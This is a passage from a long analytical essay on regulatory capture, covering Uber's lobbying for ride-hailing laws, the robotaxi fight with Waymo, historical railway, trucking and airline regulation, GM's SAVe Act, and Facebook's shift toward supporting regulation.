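| Limit on working hours | 12 in 24 | 12 in 24 | None |
| Limit on surge pricing | Yes | No | No |

Uber had a commercial reason to object to fingerprinting. Nearly half of its drivers quit within a year, and many drove only a few hours a week. A company that needs 10,000 drivers and loses half of them every year has to recruit 5,000 a year to stay the same size. If one applicant in five gives up because of a trip to a fingerprinting office, it has to find 6,250 applicants. Taxi companies, whose drivers already had to give fingerprints, also had a commercial reason to want the rule for everyone.

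None of this settles whether fingerprint checks make passengers safer. Supporters argue that the checks stop applicants from passing under someone else's name. Opponents point out that police files often record an arrest but not that the charges were later dropped, so a fingerprint check may exclude harmless people. A legislature could reasonably have decided either way. The removal of the cities' limit on working hours is harder for the companies to defend, because tired drivers are dangerous and the state set no limit of its own.

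### Did Uber capture its regulators?

Stigler's theory is about established industries that get the regulation they want, but in ride-hailing the established taxi industry mostly lost. Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018) conclude in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* that the politics of Uber doesn't fit existing models of regulation, and they call this kind of politics "challenger capture".

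They describe two steps. First, an entrant successfully ignores the existing rules without getting them repealed. Then a political fight over how to regulate it produces another set of rules, which apply alongside the old ones. A taxi driver still needs the city's permit, while an Uber driver on the same street works under a different law. Customers and drivers had little independent power in these fights and depended on Uber or its opponents to represent them. This worked better for customers than for drivers, whose complaints mostly ended up in court and had not succeeded there by 2018.

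Capture also requires harm to the public interest, and the TNC laws did a lot of good. They let people get rides more quickly and cheaply, often in places where taxis had been scarce, and they ended a system in which a permit to drive a cab could cost more than a house. Most of the state bills won more than 70 percent support from both parties. That could reflect good lobbying, but also that constituents liked the service.

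The TNC laws also don't look like capture through entry barriers. Annual registration often cost $5,000 or less. Houston's old rule charged a company 2 percent of its gross revenue, which is more than $5,000 for any company with revenue above $250,000. The flat fee favored Uber, but it would not have stopped a serious competitor. Insurance cost more, but it protects passengers.

The better charge is that the companies achieved corrosive capture of some details of the new laws. Borkholder and colleagues object that weak state laws generally required only a policy against discrimination, which disabled passengers could not enforce. If a state could have legalised Uber and also kept a limit on working hours, the public lost something to the companies' influence even though it was better off overall. Carpenter and Moss would call that weak capture, and the remedy would be to restore the missing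 protections rather than the medallion system.

### Where it didn't work

Uber's strategy failed in Germany. The company launched its cheap service there in spring 2014, and taxi companies immediately went to court. A national taxi-hailing service asked for a nationwide ban, and a Frankfurt court granted an injunction that September and confirmed the ban in March 2015. Few drivers signed up, so passengers in Munich waited a long time for a car, and Uber never gained a large group of customers who would defend it.

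Thelen explains the difference mainly by where the fight took place. American taxi companies had to fight city by city, while Uber played cities and states off against each other. German taxi associations worked nationally and quickly took the dispute to court, where 20,000 emails would not have helped Uber. This fits well with the published version of Pollman and Barry's paper (2017), in which they expect regulatory entrepreneurs to do best when challenging state and local laws through politics instead of litigation.

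In Sweden, where the government had deregulated taxis before Uber arrived, Uber had more success at first. One Stockholm taxi company's head of marketing welcomed it. The dispute there was about tax. Taxi companies, unions and tax authorities wanted Uber drivers to declare their income, and they appealed to the public as taxpayers. Sweden eventually barred Uber's service that used unlicensed drivers but changed its taxi rules so that Uber could continue with licensed ones.

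Germany's ban protected existing taxi companies, as Stigler would have predicted, so it isn't evidence that Germany resisted capture. The German government's own competition advisers warned against defending "outdated business models". Sweden seems to have done better, by asking Uber to obey the rules that had a clear public purpose and relaxing some of the others.

Bisom-Rapp and Coiquaud (2026) argue that research on platform companies has paid too little attention to governments, which can help capture happen or prevent it. A government that can't explain to the public why it opposes a change is in a weak position. German politicians could say they were defending the law against a company that ignored it, while American politicians feared looking hostile to technology.

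### A pledge to keep self-driving cars in fleets

Once Uber and Lyft were large and legal, they had a market position to protect. *Regulation Uber Alles*, an article that supports them against "taxi cartels", warned that Uber might also capture regulators if it got the chance.

The first suspicious case concerned self-driving cars. In 2017 nine non-profits, including the World Resources Institute (WRI), an environmental research organisation, wrote ten Shared Mobility Principles for Livable Cities. WRI (2018) announced that 15 companies, including Uber and Lyft, had endorsed them. Most of the principles were uncontroversial, such as planning cities and transport together. The tenth was that self-driving cars in dense urban areas "should be operated only in shared fleets".

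There is a serious argument for this. People drive less than they otherwise would because driving takes up their time. WRI cites an estimate that a car without a driver would cost about 10 cents per kilometre to run. If two hours of parking cost $20, an owner could instead let the car drive around empty at 20 kilometres per hour for about $4. If thousands of owners did that, the streets would be full of empty cars. Shared fleets would also let people pay for a seat without buying a car, and leave maintenance and software updates to professionals.

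The Manhattan Institute's *Uber Wants to Ban Private Autonomous Vehicles* replied that the principle would presumably require a ban on privately owned self-driving cars in those areas. Uber and Lyft already ran the leading platforms for shared rides, and the think tank suspected they wanted to prevent competition from companies such as Waymo, Ford and BMW. Taxi companies had used similar arguments against Uber and Lyft a few years earlier.

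Part of this criticism is right. A city could deal with congestion without a ban by charging cars for each kilometre they drive, and charging more when they are empty. The same list of principles recommended fair user fees that would cover the cost of congestion, so a company that cared only about traffic could have supported those fees without supporting the ban.

But the principle would have done little to hurt Waymo, which operates its cars as a fleet and would have complied. It would have hurt carmakers that wanted to sell self-driving cars to individuals. The companies also don't seem to have come up with the principle. Planetizen's *The Future of Mobility in Cities* (2017) carried the full text in October 2017, months before WRI announced the companies' support. They endorsed an anticompetitive idea that suited them, but this is weak evidence that they lobbied against competition, because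 the idea was someone else's and the endorsement was a pledge rather than a bill.

### New York's pay formula

In 2018 New York City set a minimum that ride-hailing companies had to pay drivers for each trip. Drivers earn nothing while they wait for a passenger, so the city divided the pay for a trip's time and distance by the share of working time that a car is occupied:

minimum pay = (pay for time + pay for distance) / share of time occupied

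If the time and distance on a trip are worth $10, a company whose cars are occupied 58 percent of the time must pay $17.24. A company at 50 percent must pay $20, or 16 percent more. The formula discourages companies from putting more cars on the road than they need, which helps both traffic and drivers.

Lyft and Juno, a smaller competitor, sued the city, saying that the formula favoured Uber. Their argument is plausible because the next passenger is likely to be closer in a bigger network, so the cars should spend less time empty. If Uber's cars were busier than its rivals' cars, the rivals would have to pay more for each trip, and the gap might widen as they lost customers.

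The numbers at the time did not support this very well. Uber and Lyft were both at 58 percent, while Via, a much smaller company, was at 70 percent and would have had to pay only $14.29 for the $10 trip. Via specialised in shared rides, so a company could evidently do well under the formula without being large.

Even a company with busier cars might not profit from the rule. As a rough guide, a firm in Kennard's model of two competing firms gains only if its own cost rises by less than half as much as its rival's. If both companies used to pay $15 for the trip, the busier one, at 58 percent, now pays $2.24 more and the other, at 50 percent, pays $5 more, so the busier company gains slightly. If both used to pay $14, the increases are $3.24 and $6, and both lose. The busier company gains only if pay was already above about $14.50.

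Uber had opposed the pay bill, so it evidently did not expect to benefit. It might have changed its mind later, as Xcel did about renewable energy in Colorado, but a company can't have captured a regulator that overruled its objections. The formula is a public-interest rule that could have helped a large firm under some conditions.

### The cap and the Teslas

In August 2018 New York also stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars. Uber had beaten a similar proposal in 2015 with its emails and its "de Blasio" button, but this time it lost. The city wanted to reduce congestion and stop more and more drivers from competing for the same passengers.

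A cap like this hurts a growing company, but it can hurt a new one far more. The effect is much like that of a grandfather clause, because Uber and Lyft already had tens of thousands of cars working for them in the city. Anyone starting a rival service had to persuade some of those drivers to switch or find another way to get licensed cars.

In 2021 Revel, a New York company that rented out electric mopeds, planned to use the city's exemption for electric cars to run a ride-hailing service with a fleet of Teslas. The Taxi and Limousine Commission, the city agency that regulates taxis and ride-hailing, closed the exemption before Revel could launch.

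To Revel, this looked a lot like a rule written to keep it out, and it certainly protected Uber and Lyft from a new competitor. The commission said that New York already had enough ride-hailing cars and that an unlimited exemption would have undone the cap. It wanted existing cars to become electric instead. That reasoning is coherent, since an electric car takes up as much road as any other.

The decision may still have been bad. The city could have given Revel 50 licences, or auctioned a few hundred a year, without causing much traffic. But the timing alone doesn't show that Uber or Lyft asked for the change. Taxi drivers and existing ride-hailing drivers also stood to gain from fewer competitors, and the commission had its own policy to defend. Without evidence that a company pushed for it, the Revel case shows only that a regulator can protect incumbents while pursuing another goal.

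### Uber against Waymo

Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, have put Uber in the position taxi companies were in around 2012. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now provides more than 500,000 rides a week in 11 American cities. Uber and Waymo are also partners, and passengers in Atlanta ordered Waymo's cars through Uber's app.

Uber took a much humbler tone in a May 2026 policy paper than in its earlier campaigns. Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026) reports that Uber acknowledged some drivers would lose their jobs and cities had legitimate worries about congestion and safety. Uber recommended a "hybrid network" in which human drivers and robotaxis share a platform for many years. Robotaxi companies tend to serve only dense areas, where they make the most money, and human drivers can serve passengers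 everywhere else.

Uber has also lobbied to make this compulsory. According to The Next Web's *Uber lost the self-driving race. Now it wants to write the rules* (2026), it is asking for laws in Washington, DC, and New Jersey that would require any robotaxi service to offer human drivers on the same platform. Under one New Jersey draft, human drivers would have to provide 85 percent of the rides for three years.

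That rule would barely constrain Uber at first. A platform with 850,000 human-driven rides a week could add 150,000 robotaxi rides and still comply. A company with no human drivers could not legally offer any rides, so Waymo would have to recruit a huge workforce it doesn't need or put its cars on the app of a company that already has one. If Waymo chose Uber's app, Uber would collect a share of its rival's fares. Joining Uber or Lyft would be by far the easiest way to comply. The Next Web's claim that the laws would force robotaxis onto Uber's app is slightly overstated, since Lyft has drivers too.

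Uber gives several public reasons. Its policy chief, Javi Correoso, told the DC Council that each driverless car displaces about four drivers and that some older or disabled passengers need a person's help. Uber also argues that a market with only robotaxis would give Waymo a monopoly. These concerns are real, and the one about monopoly has substance because few companies can build a robotaxi.

However, a city could deal with each of them more directly. It could make robotaxi companies serve every neighbourhood and provide wheelchair-accessible cars, and it could tax their rides to help drivers who lose work. To prevent a monopoly, it could make sure several companies got permits. None of this would require a company to also run a ride-hailing business with human drivers. Greg Rogers of the Innovation Majority Institute, a think tank, called Uber's plan an attempt at "regulatory capture".

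*Uber Is Suddenly Sticking up for Workers' Rights Now Robotaxis Are Here* (Sheera, 2026) reports that Uber is working with labour unions in Washington and New Jersey after years of opposing drivers' attempts to unionise. The unions fit the role of "Baptists", who support regulation on moral grounds, better than Uber does, although their members' jobs are also at stake.

Waymo is also lobbying in its own interest. It wants cities to allow fully driverless services as soon as possible. Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026) puts its federal lobbying spending at more than $1 million between April and June 2026, close to Uber's. The DC bill it supported included a per-mile tax and permit fees so high that, according to critics, only the biggest companies could pay them. If the critics are right, both sides were asking for a barrier to entry.

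Only some of Uber and Waymo's lobbying spending concerns robotaxis. In *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*, Jefferson (2026) reports that together they spent more than $15 million lobbying New York State officials in the first half of 2026, but $12.7 million of that came from an Uber-backed group that wanted to change the state's insurance law.

Uber has not yet got its rule. New Jersey's pending bill did not include the requirement, according to eWeek's *Uber and Waymo Push Competing Visions for Federal Robotaxi Rules*. In DC, the bill's sponsor, Charles Allen, revised it in November 2026. The new version would have limited each operator to 200 vehicles and given ride-hailing drivers a right to bargain collectively, which Uber is unlikely to have asked for (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). Three days later, a council committee voted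 the bill down (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). Waymo still can't run cars in the city without someone behind the wheel, which helps Uber whether or not its lobbying had much to do with it.

Uber's hybrid-network campaign is the only episode in this history with good evidence that the company itself asked for a law that would keep a competitor out. No legislature has passed the rule, so the campaign counts only as attempted capture. In the Shared Mobility Principles, Uber and Lyft endorsed a restriction that others had written, and New York City imposed its pay formula and its cap against Uber's wishes. The TNC laws, which the companies did the most to shape, made it easier for anyone to compete with taxis, and their harms fell mainly on drivers and on cities that wanted stricter rules.

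## What do railways, trucking, airlines and carmakers show about safety rules and competition?

American transport companies asked governments to restrain their competitors long before Uber existed. The railways are the oldest of these cases and the one historians have argued about most.

### Did the railways want the Interstate Commerce Act?

In the 1880s a farmer or mine owner in a small American town often had only one railway, and it charged monopoly prices. Several railways competed between big cities such as Chicago and New York. They tried to keep prices up by forming pools, in which they shared traffic or revenue, but the pools often broke down. As a result, sending coal part of the way along a line could cost more than sending it the whole way.

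The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 banned pools, made railways publish their rates, and required those rates to be reasonable. Its short-haul clause barred a railway from charging more for a shorter trip than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction. Congress also set up the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to enforce the Act. The public reason for the law was fairness to freight shippers, and safety had little to do with it.

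Kolko (2015), in *Railroads and Regulations, 1877-1916*, first published in 1965, argued that the railways welcomed federal regulation because their own pools could not keep prices stable, and that they preferred one federal regulator to many hostile state ones. Most historians had believed that farmers and other shippers demanded the law and that the railways fought it. Kolko called the railways "the most important single advocates of federal regulation" in this period. Harbeson (1967), in *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916*, points out that Kolko also conceded that the railways did not strictly start the movement and could not have won without some shippers' support.

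Congress banned pools over the railways' objections, which is a serious problem for Kolko's theory. Albert Fink, who managed the railways' main pool, told the Senate in 1879 that he approved of published rates and a ban on secret discounts, but he wanted the government to legalise pools and enforce them. Even the Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, which is sympathetic to Kolko, describes the ban on pools as the railways' main objection to an earlier version of the bill.

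Econlib's *Gabriel Kolko's "Political Capitalism"* adds that Kolko paid too little attention to what kind of commission the railways would accept. A commission that only publicised complaints threatened them much less than one that could set rates. The 1887 commission was closer to the first. According to the magazine Regulation (2015), it could not suspend a rate while investigating it, and the federal courts consistently stopped it from taking more power.

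In *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987) offer a better explanation, in which some railways and some of their customers both gained. Suppose a railway carries 100 tons a day from a small town to the coast at $10 a ton, and 100 tons a day from Chicago, through the same town, at $6 a ton. The short-haul clause forces it to bring the two rates together. If it charges $8.50 for both and shippers send about as much as before, it loses $150 a day on the town's freight and gains $250 on Chicago's.

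Other railways could undercut the new Chicago rate, but the clause makes a price war less attractive to them too. Before the Act, this railway would have lost $100 a day on freight it already carried if it cut the Chicago rate by a dollar. Now it would have to cut the town's rate as well, so it would lose $200 a day. Prices between big cities can therefore rise without a pool.

Share prices fit this explanation fairly well. Gilligan and colleagues estimate that railway shares gained about 6 percent on average from the news that federal regulation was coming and that the commission would apply the clause. The gains were larger for railways that earned a high return on their capital, a sign of local monopoly in the model. Belonging to a successful cartel made no significant difference. Shares in coal mines, which shipped over short distances, also rose. These estimates rest on only a few groups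 of railways, and gains in share prices don't show that the railways asked for the law.

The Act doesn't look much like capture. Small-town shippers had a real grievance and got lower rates, while shippers in big cities paid more. The main provisions did not stop anyone from building a new railway. The Supreme Court also soon weakened the short-haul clause, ruling in 1897 that a railway could ignore it where boats competed for long-distance freight.

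### Trucks that passed two stations

Trucks were a bigger threat to the railways than the ICC. They were best at short trips and small loads, where railways had been able to charge the most. Cato Institute research describes railway pressure and lawsuits as the main forces behind state regulation of trucks and buses between 1914 and 1931. California, for example, began regulating them only after the railways sued its commission. In the mid-1920s the Supreme Court limited this strategy by ruling that states could not control trucking across their borders.

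But states could still limit the weight of a truck, and by the early 1930s all of them did. There is a good public reason for such limits, since heavy trucks damage roads and are dangerous in a crash. George Stigler, whose theory was that industries generally acquire the regulation they live under, suspected that the limits also followed the railways' interests. He tested this with data from 1930 to 1933, using an equation of the form

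weight limit = a + b × farm trucks + c × average rail haul + d × share of good roads

Stigler expected farmers to lobby for higher weight limits, and he measured their interest by farm trucks, the number of trucks per 1,000 agricultural workers in a state. He also expected the public to accept heavier trucks where the roads were better. He measured the railways' interests by the rail haul, the distance a typical load of freight travelled by train. Where trains mostly carried freight a long way, trucks took little of their business, so the railways had less reason to ask for a low limit.

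The results matched Stigler's predictions. For each extra 100 miles of average rail haul, a state's limit was about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks and 7,900 pounds higher for six-wheel trucks. He reported that all three factors were statistically significant, but his table shows that road quality was not significant for six-wheel trucks. Together, the three factors accounted for half of the variation between states in the four-wheel limits and a quarter in the six-wheel limits.

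A more serious weakness is that long rail hauls may reflect sparse population, an objection Carrigan and Coglianese relay from Daniel Carpenter, one of the scholars who proposed the stricter test for capture. Sparsely populated states tend to have long rail hauls because their towns are far apart. They also have fewer people for a heavy truck to hit, so a legislature that cared only about safety might allow heavier trucks. Stigler could have added population density to his equation, but ProMarket notes that he ran only the simplest regressions, without such checks.

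Stigler's best evidence comes from Texas and Louisiana, which let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more. A truck that served two stations was competing with the train between them. It did no more damage to each mile of road than a truck that served one, so it is hard to think of a safety reason for halving its load.

### Licences for the truckers who were already there

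The Motor Carrier Act of 1935 put interstate trucking under the Interstate Commerce Commission, closing the gap the Supreme Court had left. The railways wanted this, and much of the organised trucking industry came to support it. During the Depression, anyone who could get a truck could offer to carry freight cheaply. Supporters of the Act argued that this "destructive" competition drove truckers to overwork themselves and neglect repairs.

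The Act let the ICC set safety rules, including maximum hours for drivers, but it also required truckers to get a licence and let the ICC control their rates. Firms operating before June 1935 could get their licences through a grandfather clause. A newcomer had to prove that the public needed its service, and existing truckers could argue that it was not needed. A newcomer with safe trucks and well-rested drivers could therefore be refused a licence because other firms already served the route.

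The number of licensed carriers fell steadily over the next three decades, while the freight they carried grew enormously. By the time Stigler wrote, the ICC was receiving more than 5,000 applications a year for new licences. He pointed out that, although one might argue that railways need large firms, nobody could make a respectable argument that trucking does. A person can start a trucking business with one truck and sell it if the business fails.

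Congress made it much easier to enter interstate trucking in 1980. Teske, Best and Mintrom (1994) found that this benefited the public at the expense of truckers who had enjoyed monopoly profits. But truckers still strongly influenced most state regulators, who governed trips within a single state. If supporters of the old system had mainly cared about tired drivers, they could have kept the limits on hours and let newcomers in. Congress did something like this in 1994, when it overrode most state control of truckers' prices, routes and services but let states keep their safety rules and weight limits.

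### Forty years without a new airline

The airlines lobbied for a similar law and got it in 1938. The argument was again that too much competition would bankrupt companies and tempt them to save money on safety. Congress created what became the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), gave the existing airlines permanent rights to their routes, and required anyone else to apply. Stigler noted that by 1971 the board had not allowed any new trunk airlines (those flying the main routes between big cities).

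The board also controlled fares. Airlines that flew only within California were outside its authority and tended to charge less. Airlines also received $1.5 billion in air-mail subsidies from taxpayers up to 1968, even for planes that carried no mail, and they didn't have to share the money with new trunk airlines.

Companies in a regulated industry sometimes support removing barriers to entry. Congress deregulated air cargo shortly before passenger air travel. *Deregulating Transportation* (Regulation, 1978) reports that all the firms that mainly carried air freight supported the change, including Flying Tiger and Federal Express. Federal Express was growing quickly, and the Civil Aeronautics Board's rules had confined it to small planes. The big passenger airlines, for which cargo was a minor business, objected only mildly.

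The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 then phased out the board's control over passenger routes and fares, and new airlines no longer had to prove that the public needed them. The board closed at the end of 1984. The Federal Aviation Administration, a separate agency, went on certifying aircraft, licensing pilots, checking maintenance and requiring new airlines to prove that they could fly safely.

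Airline deregulation gave travellers more flights at lower cost, according to a 1990 government study cited by the FTC, the agency that enforces American competition law. But many of the new airlines failed or merged with older ones, so deregulation did not produce lasting competition on every route. Railway rates also fell, by about 22 percent on average after inflation, in the decade after Congress loosened railway regulation in 1980.

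Fatal accidents per flight kept falling after 1978, as they had before. This is good evidence against the warning that price competition would make airlines more dangerous. It doesn't show that competition made flying safer, because better aircraft and navigation probably explain much of the decline. At the least, any pressure to save money on maintenance was not strong enough to reverse the trend while the safety regulator stayed in place.

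Taxi medallions are a local example of the same pattern. New York limited the number of its cabs in 1937, when unemployed men were crowding into the trade, and then issued no new medallions for almost sixty years. Congestion and reckless driving were reasonable concerns, and the city also inspected cabs and licensed drivers. But medallion buyers were paying for protection from competition, and that money did not make their cabs safer.

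### General Motors writes itself into the law

In 2016 General Motors (GM) sought a law on who could run a robotaxi service. A bill that reached the Michigan Senate that May would have allowed what it called SAVE projects, in which a company offers the public rides in its own self-driving cars. Vision Systems Design's *Bill backed by GM would prohibit tech companies from testing autonomous vehicles* (2017) reports that GM helped draft the bill. Similar bills in other states became known as SAVe Acts, from "Safe Autonomous Vehicle".

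The Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill No. 996* (2016) sounds like a set of safety requirements. It requires a company to certify that its cars can obey traffic law and that they have an automated driving system, a data recorder, and equipment that calls for help after a crash. The company must also keep records of incidents, insure the cars, and accept liability when the driving system is at fault.

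But a company must first certify that it is a motor vehicle manufacturer, and under the next sentence anyone who isn't one "may not participate". The original version defined a manufacturer as a company that had made and distributed cars in the United States that met federal safety standards, which cover things like brakes and airbags. This definition excluded Waymo, which had driven more than two million miles, but a carmaker could qualify without ever having tested a self-driving car on a public road.

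The Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency's *Automated Vehicles; Driving & Testing* (2017) explains that the state does not have to approve a company's certification or monitor its service. The law therefore strictly limited who could take part but was lax about how well the cars drove. GM could meet the limits on who could take part without spending anything, because it already made cars.

### GM's case for the clause

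GM's lobbyist Harry Lightsey said that "public acceptance of the technology is going to be very critical" and that one company's unsafe cars could have very harmful repercussions. Fox Business' *GM, Tech Industry at Loggerheads Over Self-Driving Cars* also quotes him as saying that GM had no problem with technology companies that could show they were responsible and accountable for their product. William Lamberth, who sponsored the Tennessee bill, trusted carmakers because they tested every new car extensively. He added that a technology company could always partner with a carmaker.

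The worry about public acceptance was reasonable. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona, and Uber stopped testing for months. But being a manufacturer did not guarantee safety. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, GM's self-driving company, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and GM stopped funding its robotaxi business the following year.

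Evidence available at the time also weakened the case for the clause. *The SAVe Act* (Lange, Licht and colleagues, 2017) compared the reports that 11 companies had filed with California's motor vehicle department for 2016. Technology companies had driven hundreds of thousands more self-driving miles than carmakers had, and their human drivers had to take over much less often. These reports are a crude measure, because a company can get a better result by choosing easier roads, but they were more relevant than whether the company had built cars before.

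Lange and colleagues, competition lawyers, found other details that seemed to suit GM. The required crash-notification equipment resembled OnStar, which GM owned. They also objected that some versions of the bill protected carmakers from lawsuits over modifications made without their consent, but did not protect their competitors. This objection is weaker in Michigan because, according to the Fiscal Agency, the final law extends the protection to companies that make automated driving systems.

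### A door wide enough for Waymo

Waymo and Uber complained, and Michigan changed its definition of a manufacturer before the bills became law in December 2016. The Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill No. 995* (2016) also counts a company as a manufacturer if it has made self-driving cars in the United States that meet federal standards, has tested self-driving cars for at least a million miles on public roads with a test driver, and has $10 million of insurance or an equivalent.

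Waymo already had the required million miles, but a start-up with 20 cars that each drove 100 miles a day would need 500 days to reach that total. So the amendment dealt with the complaint of a company that could afford lobbyists, but left much of the barrier in place for later entrants. It wasn't entirely clear that the amendment helped Waymo either, since Waymo fitted its technology to cars that other companies built. Bryant Walker Smith, an expert on self-driving car law, called the compromise poorly worded.

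The clause may also not have been a complete ban. The law firm Miller Canfield's *Michigan’s New Automated Vehicle Legislation* argued that another company might still be able to run a robotaxi service outside the new system. But that company would have had to negotiate with every city, while the law protected the manufacturers' services from city fees and regulation until the end of 2022.

### The copies in other states

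GM then took the idea to other states, and by April 2017 legislators had introduced versions in Georgia, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Oregon and Tennessee. Most of the bills left out Michigan's compromise, though the Illinois bill had a similar exception for companies with a million test miles, and Oregon's defined manufacturers more broadly.

Lightsey told the Associated Press, "These bills aren't being introduced at GM's urging." Several legislators contradicted him. The Illinois sponsor, Mike Zalewski, said GM had approached him and mentioned its success in Michigan. In Maryland, William Ferguson said he had introduced a bill at GM's urging, partly because he hoped the company would expand a factory near Baltimore. He later clarified that GM had not explicitly promised to do so.

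Lowy (2017), in *GM bill is self-driving and self-interested*, also lists GM's contributions to sponsors, which were mostly between $2,000 and $3,500. The legislators who answered said the money had not influenced them, and such small sums probably didn't matter much. The prospect of factory jobs seems a better explanation for Ferguson's interest, and GM's car dealers gave it allies in local politics nationwide.

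Some legislators turned GM down. Faith Winter in Colorado said she and her colleagues didn't want to "pick winners and losers". In Arizona, the governor's staff and legislators invited GM and its competitors to a meeting, where everyone except GM opposed the proposal. Bob Worsley, the Republican who chaired the state senate's transportation committee, called the proposal protectionist.

The opponents included other carmakers, although the rule seemed to favour carmakers. Ford and Volvo belonged to a coalition with Lyft, Uber and Waymo that said the bills would "favor one company". Ford could presumably have certified itself just as GM could. The companies probably disagreed because they had different business plans. GM had bought Cruise in 2016 and could build the whole service itself. Volvo was supplying cars to Uber, and a law that made the manufacturer own or control the fleet would have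 hurt one of its customers. Audi feared that the bills would exclude its partly self-driving cars, which still needed a driver ready to take over.

Their opposition made it much harder for GM to present the clause as the car industry's view of safety. It also gave legislators a quick way to check GM's argument that only manufacturers could be trusted. If that were true, other manufacturers with equally good records should have had less reason to object.

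Tennessee passed its law in the spring of 2017, but without the clause. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 151* (2017) requires that the car met federal safety standards when it was made, can obey traffic law, and can reach a safe state if its driving system fails. Until July 2021 the car also needed $5 million of insurance. Nothing in the enacted text limits the law to manufacturers, although the Mercatus Center wrote that it excludes Uber and Waymo. The bills in the other five states apparently never became law, so Michigan was the only state where GM got its clause, and only in a weaker form.

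The SAVe Act is a well-documented attempt at entry-barrier capture. Sponsors named the company that had approached them, and the clause shut out competitors on grounds that had little to do with how safely their cars drove. It mostly failed because the companies it would have excluded were rich and well organised, unlike the truckers who applied to the ICC for licences every year.

### Rules about companies and rules about vehicles

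Tennessee kept the safety conditions and dropped the restriction on who could compete, much as Congress had done with airlines. In both cases the two were easy to separate. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether an outsider could enter the market by being safer. Any company could under the Tennessee law, but Waymo could not have under GM's original bill, and a new airline could not under the CAB, however good its pilots were.

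Price controls fail the same test. A minimum freight rate may leave a trucker with more money for repairs, but it doesn't require the trucker to spend the money that way. A government concerned about bad brakes can inspect them instead.

Michigan's million-mile requirement is harder to classify. Experience on public roads gives a regulator some evidence about safety, and outsiders can gain it through their own effort. But the requirement ignores how the cars performed, so a company that drove a million miles badly could qualify while a better one with 900,000 miles had to wait. Meeting it is also a fixed cost, which burdens small firms most.

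An insurance requirement like Tennessee's has some of the same effect, because a new company may struggle to find an insurer. But insurers have a reason to charge more for cars that are more likely to crash, so at least part of the cost depends on how dangerous a company's cars are.

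## Did other online platforms take the same path, and what happened to smaller firms?

Uber at first ignored taxi law, then helped write its replacement. Social media, daily fantasy sports and cryptocurrency companies have also gone from resisting or avoiding regulation to asking for it, though only the fantasy sports companies followed Uber's route closely.

### Facebook changes its mind

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects American websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, so for years Facebook mainly wanted governments to leave the rules as they were. It told German politicians that its own moderation made a hate-speech law unnecessary. It also quietly lobbied against the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018. Both efforts failed (Meyer, 2019, *Mark Zuckerberg Has Made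 the Case Against a Fragmented Internet*).

In California, Facebook was one of five companies that each gave $200,000 to fight a ballot measure on privacy, according to CalMatters (2018). The measure would have let people forbid companies to sell or share their personal data. Facebook stopped funding the opposition in April 2018, while Congress was questioning its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about how it protected users' data. But in an email quoted by KQED, the company told the measure's backers that it was still "flawed" and that it hoped the legislature would find a better solution.

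A year later, Zuckerberg called for laws on harmful content, elections, privacy and data portability (letting people move their data from one service to another) in an article that the Los Angeles Times published as *The internet needs new rules. Let’s start in these four areas* (2019). He now wanted more countries to adopt privacy laws like the GDPR.

Facebook already did much of what Zuckerberg proposed. It published reports on the harmful content it removed, and he suggested that every major internet service do so quarterly. It also already checked the identity of political advertisers in many countries and kept a public archive of their advertisements. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that dominant technology companies often promote standards that mirror their own practices, knowing that competitors with fewer resources will struggle to comply. The proposals on content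 reports and political advertising fit that description. Data portability fits it less well because it makes leaving Facebook easier, although the version Zuckerberg preferred closely resembled Facebook's existing system for signing in to other apps.

The company also wanted more uniform rules. Its chief lobbyist, Nick Clegg, warned of an "ever-more Balkanized Internet". Meyer agrees that a single set of rules would be convenient but doubts it is possible. The GDPR, for example, lets people demand the removal of some information about themselves, which the First Amendment's protection of free speech would not allow in America.

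Zuckerberg made his most specific proposal in March 2021, in testimony to Congress (*Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg*, 2021). He said platforms should keep their legal protection for certain kinds of unlawful content only if they could show that they had adequate systems for finding and removing it. A platform with adequate systems would not be liable for a particular post they missed. A third party could define "adequate", and the definition could depend on the platform's size.

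Facebook would probably have passed easily. It had tripled its safety and security teams since 2016, to more than 35,000 people, about one for every 86,000 users. At the same ratio, a platform with a million users would need 12 people, which isn't unreasonable. But some costs, such as software that recognises terrorist videos, don't shrink with the platform. A small platform would also face more legal risk. Section 230 usually lets it get a lawsuit dismissed early, but a dispute over whether its systems were adequate could last years.

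Axios' *Zuckerberg suggests how to tweak tech's liability shield* (2021) predicted that smaller companies would resist Facebook's proposal because the biggest ones are best able to adapt to new laws. It also reported that politicians from both parties were threatening Section 230, and that Congress had already narrowed it in 2018 to fight sex trafficking. So Facebook may have offered a modest change mainly to avoid a worse one. The proposal made no progress in that Congress. Because it allowed for differences in platform size, it is weak evidence that Facebook was trying to shut out small competitors.

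### Moving age checks to the app store

Pressure on Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, increasingly concerned children. Lawmakers wanted social media companies to find out which of their users were minors. In *Parenting in a Digital World Is Hard. Congress Can Make It Easier* (Davis, 2023), Meta's head of safety instead supported a federal law requiring app stores to get a parent's approval whenever someone under 16 downloads an app. In practice, this requirement would apply mostly to Apple and Google, which run the two largest stores.

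Utah passed a law like this in March 2025, and Fortune (2025) reports that Meta welcomed it in a joint statement with Snapchat. Meta's *Why Social Media Bans Alone Can’t Solve the Age Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports that by June 2026, Texas, Louisiana, Alabama and California had passed similar laws, and legislators had introduced bills in more than half the states.

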